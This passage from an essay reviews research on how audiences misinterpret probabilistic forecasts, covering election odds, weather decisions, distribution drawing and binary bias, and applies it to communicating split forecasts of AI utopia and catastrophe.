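A reader who sees only the story about catastrophe doesn't get that warning. Their estimate rises from 30% to 40%, nothing prompts them to add up the alternatives, and they may feel better informed. This is a reason to show the full distribution of outcomes next to any single story. It also supports Carpenter and colleagues' proposal to separate writers from underwriters.

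When events surprised them, foxes moved their probabilities about 59% as far as Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs 19%, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. In the earlier example of short-term questions, a yes about month-long software projects should have raised the chance of rapid AI progress from 20% to 46%. At those rates, a fox would stop at about 35% and a hedgehog at about 25%. A forecaster who publishes such questions should therefore work out the new probabilities in advance, because experts who adjust by feel will probably adjust too little.

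### An 87% chance heard as a landslide

In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race. Some saw a candidate's predicted vote share, some saw the candidate's chance of winning, and some saw both. A predicted vote share of 55% and an 87% chance of winning described the same state of the race, but readers interpreted them very differently.

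| What people read | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they gave |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate will get 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| The candidate has an 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who read that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning expected a landslide, yet they put the candidate's chance of winning below 87%. Many seem to have confused vote share with the chance of winning, since 38% of all participants gave the same number for both. Among those who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of it.

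A similar mistake about AI would be to hear "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" as "AI will kill 10% of people". The experiment didn't include a question like that, but both mistakes confuse how likely an outcome is with how large it is. A forecaster can guard against this by stating the size of the disaster separately from its probability: "There is a 10% chance that everyone dies and a 90% chance that this doesn't happen."

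The pull towards 50% might matter more for split forecasts. If people treated Amodei's 25% chance of disaster as these participants treated the 87%, they would interpret it as roughly 37% and his 75% as 63%, so the forecast would seem closer to even odds than he meant. This is an extrapolation from elections, where people know that polls have missed before.

Westwood and colleagues had 1,171 people play a voting game for money. Voting cost $1 and made a player's team more likely to win, and each player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Voting fell by 3.4% when the chance of winning was 20 points away from even, and by 6.9% when it was 40 points away. Changes in the predicted vote share had no detectable effect. If the same holds for AI, people who hear that utopia is nearly certain, or that doom is, may decide that nothing they do matters. A split forecast gives them less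 reason to think so, which would be an advantage if studies confirmed it.

Other studies have also found the effect on beliefs, but the effect on behaviour is disputed. The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the argument in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). Nate Silver had said that the paper shouldn't have been published, because its participants were underconfident about who would win. But Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen separately found that people form more extreme beliefs when they see a candidate's chance of winning than when they see the margin, in six studies with 2,995 people and in a dozen more. In one study, people who saw Hillary Clinton's chance of winning in 2016 expected her to get 60.5% of the vote, when the forecast was 52.6%.

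Urminsky and Shen pooled four studies with 854 people and found no significant effect on whether people intended to vote. Westwood and colleagues found no clear effect in their survey either, where about 93% of participants said they would vote regardless of what they had read. Messing's side replies that saying so takes no effort, which is why they built the game. Gelman says he doesn't know whether forecasts change turnout, and that seems right, since a game with small payments is weak evidence about a national election.

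Urminsky also points out that margins mislead people in the other direction, by making a likely winner seem to have only an even chance. So a forecaster can't avoid misleading people just by dropping probabilities. Showing both the margin and the probability cut the share of people who made the worst mistake, giving the chance of winning as the vote share, from 8.6% to 2.1%. It did not make people's estimates of the chance of winning more accurate.

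### When to salt the roads

Weather experiments are more encouraging about probabilities. In LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, 304 students acted as managers who keep a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 simulated days, they saw a forecast of the overnight low and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting cost $6,000 if the temperature reached freezing, so a manager should salt whenever the chance of freezing is above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. Students who did well earned a few real dollars.

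All four groups saw the expected temperature, and three also saw additional information. The table gives results for students who began with the more accurate forecasts.

| Extra information | Average loss per day compared with the best choices | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of freezing, as a percentage | $223 | 2.58 |
| The number of days out of 100 "like this" on which it freezes | $205 | 2.82 |
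| A recommendation to salt or not | $293 | 2.21 |
| Nothing | $330 | 2.14 |

Students with either kind of probability did better and trusted the forecasts more. Percentages and frequencies worked about equally well, unlike in the heart attack problem, where frequencies had a large benefit. The recommendation was correct by the 17% rule every day, but the students who got it didn't do significantly better than those who got nothing. This is discouraging for officials who hope to advise the public about AI without explaining their reasoning, although the advice in the experiment came from an anonymous computer system and not from a trusted institution.

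LeClerc also doubled the size of the forecast errors for half of the days. Everyone did worse on those days, but the performance of students given probabilities fell less. When salting was the right choice, these students salted more often with the less accurate forecasts (72% of the time, compared with 64%), while the others salted less often (58%, compared with 63%).

Among students who saw the less accurate forecasts first, however, the probabilities made no significant difference to decisions or trust, and these students had less trust even in the accurate forecasts that came later. An audience that has already seen several AI predictions fail may likewise get little from a well-made probability distribution.

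When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, so that salting was just worth it, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who didn't. The few who described their own rule said they began to salt, on average, at a chance of about 27% to 31%, so a number like 20% may have looked low enough to ignore. Many p(doom) estimates are 20% or lower, but a catastrophe could be so much worse than the measures needed to prevent it that the sensible threshold for acting is far below 17%. Stating that threshold alongside the probability might help, but the students had to work theirs out and almost none did.

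The salting game also gave feedback after each of its 120 decisions. People who decide about advanced AI will get one try at the most important choices, so they won't be able to learn from experience what a 20% chance is like.

CSET proposed giving two numbers for AI risk, one for the evidence in hand and one for how high the risk could be. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* provides some evidence that people can use two kinds of uncertainty at once. In its two experiments, people made more cautious decisions about freezing nights when the forecast temperatures were more spread out and when they learned that the forecasters were less confident, though the spread had the larger effect. But in that task, more uncertainty was always a reason for more caution. Someone who hears that a forecaster is unsure about both the 45% chance of utopia and the 30% chance of catastrophe can't tell whether to be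 more or less cautious.

### Drawing a whole distribution

Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, tested whether ordinary people can grasp a full distribution. The 619 online participants watched 100 numbers between 1 and 10 flash by in a minute, then predicted what another 100 numbers from the same source would look like. One group answered by placing 100 virtual balls in ten columns. Others stated key features of the distribution, such as the middle value or a range they were 90% sure about at each end.

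The group that drew the distribution gave exactly right answers for seven points along it, from the lowest ball to the highest, 49% of the time, compared with 26% for people who stated the same points. Its average error was 0.94, compared with 2.09. When people were asked to state a range that held 80% of the numbers, their ranges held only 48% to 65%, a sign of the overconfidence psychologists often find. The ranges implied by the drawings held 82%.

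People may understand much more about a distribution than they can express in a few summary numbers. The AI Impacts question that asks researchers to divide 100% among five outcomes resembles Goldstein and Rothschild's drawing task, while asking for a p(doom) resembles their request for summary numbers. This is some reason to trust the five-outcome answers more when the two differ. But Goldstein and Rothschild could check every answer against numbers that participants had just seen. A good drawing tool helps people express their beliefs about superintelligence, but it can't make those beliefs well founded.

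Urminsky reports in *Misestimating Probability Distributions of Repeated Events* that people overestimate how often a series of coin flips gives extreme results and underestimate how often it gives moderately uneven ones. Ten flips, for example, give nine or ten of the same side only about 2% of the time. Experts make the same error to a lesser degree. If people also make it when they think about AI, some of the probability they give to utopia and catastrophe could come from this error rather than from anything they know about AI.

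### Good and bad in two piles

Readers who see the whole distribution may still simplify it. The psychologists Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil found that people tend to sort graded evidence into two piles and compare the sizes, an error they call the *binary bias*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information* describes one of their six studies, in which 605 participants each read 17 claims on one topic, for example that a medicine makes hunger twice as likely or four times less likely, and then gave an overall impression. Participants relied on the number of claims on each side and gave too little weight to the strength of each claim.

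The same thing happened with bar charts, pie charts and dot plots, and when people compared menu prices or factories' carbon emissions. According to the abstract of *The Binary Bias*, people attend to whether evidence is positive or negative and weight its extremity inaccurately. Comparing the forecast from the first section with a much milder one shows how badly this could distort the way people read a split forecast.

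| Outcome | Split forecast | Mild forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 45% | 5% |
| On balance good | 10% | 50% |
| Neutral | 5% | 5% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 35% |
| Extremely bad | 30% | 5% |

Both forecasts put 55% on the good side and 40% on the bad side. A reader who compares only these totals would find them equally hopeful, although catastrophe is six times as likely in the split forecast. Fisher and Keil's participants were weighing many separate claims, and reading one person's probabilities may be different, but the results with charts suggest that readers could plausibly make this mistake. A chart for a split forecast should probably show the extreme outcomes in a different colour and give their percentages in the title.

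In the same study, the first claim people read also influenced their final impression. Amodei began his September 2026 essay on slowing down with cures for diseases. If the effect carries over, opening the same essay with the dangers would have left readers more worried, even with the same facts.

A reader can also ignore the less likely outcome. In *Belief digitization* (2020), people accepted that a less plausible explanation might be true, but ignored it when they made further predictions. A minister who did this with the split forecast would agree that catastrophe has a 30% chance and then plan only for utopia.

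### Experts who disagree, and trust

In 1999, the psychologist Michael Smithson reported that most people preferred vague estimates that experts agreed on to precise estimates that conflicted, a preference he called *conflict aversion*. For example, two experts might both say that a risk is between 5% and 25%, or one might say 5% and the other 25%. The average is 15% either way, and a listener who trusts both experts equally has about as much information in each case. People also tended to think less of the experts who disagreed.

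This gives expert panels a reason to hide their differences. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, the sceptics gave a median estimate of 0.12% and the concerned group gave 20%. Publishing "between 0.12% and 20%" would make the experts look more competent than publishing each camp's figure under its name, but it would hide the split. Naming the camps is better for policymakers, even if the experts lose some respect.

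Smithson's comparison involved several experts, whereas Amodei and Musk each give weight to two opposite outcomes. An audience might dislike this less than disagreement among experts, because one person can be in doubt without anybody being wrong. It might also dislike it more, if it takes the doubt for evasion. The preference for vague agreement doesn't show which reaction is more likely.

Stating uncertainty seems to reduce trust less than many communicators fear. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, one of which ran on the BBC News website. They presented figures such as the unemployment rate alone or with an indication of uncertainty. A numerical range lowered trust in the figure and its source only slightly. A verbal statement that the true number might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

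LeClerc's students, by contrast, trusted forecasts more when they came with probabilities, perhaps because the students saw how each forecast turned out. If the night stays mild, a forecast of a 20% chance of freezing is not wrong, but a flat prediction of 35°F usually is. Probabilities should also increase trust in AI forecasts that people can check, such as dates for particular abilities. Readers of an extinction forecast are more like the BBC's readers, who never find out the true figure. But the BBC's readers saw a narrow range around one fact, whereas AI forecasts can range from utopia to the death of everyone.

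### Forecasts with two peaks

Goldstein and Rothschild used six distribution shapes, including a flat one and several lopsided ones, but none with two peaks. They argue that a full drawing matters most when a distribution has several peaks, because a few summary statistics don't capture them. The mathematical point is surely right, but their experiment didn't test whether people can draw or read a distribution like that.

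Ranges are especially likely to hide the fact that a forecast has two peaks. *Striking a Balance* (2024) reports past research showing that readers often treat an interval as a category, as if everything inside were possible and everything outside were not. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, readers with good number skills made more accurate estimates overall but were more prone to assume that the probability was spread roughly evenly across the interval. A sentence such as "AI's effects could be anywhere from catastrophic to wonderful" would therefore suggest to them that middling outcomes have a large share of the probability, which the forecaster may not believe.

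*Striking a Balance* also describes an alternative called a hypothetical outcome plot, an animation that shows a different possible outcome in each frame. In several studies, these plots helped the general public judge distributions. For the split forecast above, about 45 frames in 100 would show an extremely good future, 30 an extremely bad one and 25 something in between. The animation would be unsettling to watch and hard to share as a single picture.

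The most direct test comes from climate science. *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (2026) compares charts that draw many individual forecasts with charts that summarise them as a confidence interval, using several distributions, one of them bimodal. The researchers predicted that drawing the forecasts separately would help most with bimodal, flat and realistic climate-model distributions, because people tend to read an interval as a bell curve with most of the probability in the middle.

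They also expected readers to take the furthest visible line as the realistic limit of what could happen. Their second experiment varies the lines' transparency and thickness to see whether this changes how far readers think the forecasts extend. This is relevant to the Dallas Fed chart, which showed extinction as one of four lines although its writers thought there was little evidence for it. If fainter lines make readers discount unlikely futures, a chart could show extinction without appearing to endorse that forecast.

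Unlike AI forecasts, climate forecasts put all outcomes on one temperature scale, and the charts in climate experiments come from scientists with no product to sell. Readers who understand the shape of a forecast may still hear a contradiction when one speaker gives substantial probability to both utopia and catastrophe. The experiments described here don't settle whether they do, or whether any format changes the policy they choose. *AI 2027* shows how the press can treat a story with two endings, but none of these studies tested such a story with and without probabilities.

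These questions would be cheap to answer. Researchers could show separate groups the split forecast as a sentence, a chart with five bars, 100 small pictures, or two stories with a probability attached to each. They would then ask every participant what the chance of catastrophe is, whether the forecaster contradicted themselves, and which of several policies to adopt. If 30% of people saw a contradiction in one format and 20% in another, about 290 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

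Studying misheard updates, like the one that followed Ferguson's testimony, requires a different design. Four experiments in a dissertation by Burgeno are a good model. Participants received a series of snow forecasts from one adviser and decided whether to close schools, to test how much a changing forecast threatens trust. In an AI version, the adviser could first put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, then lower it to 10% after governments adopt strict rules. Half of the participants would hear about the rules before the new number and half after it. Comparing how many in each group called the change a retraction would show whether the order matters.
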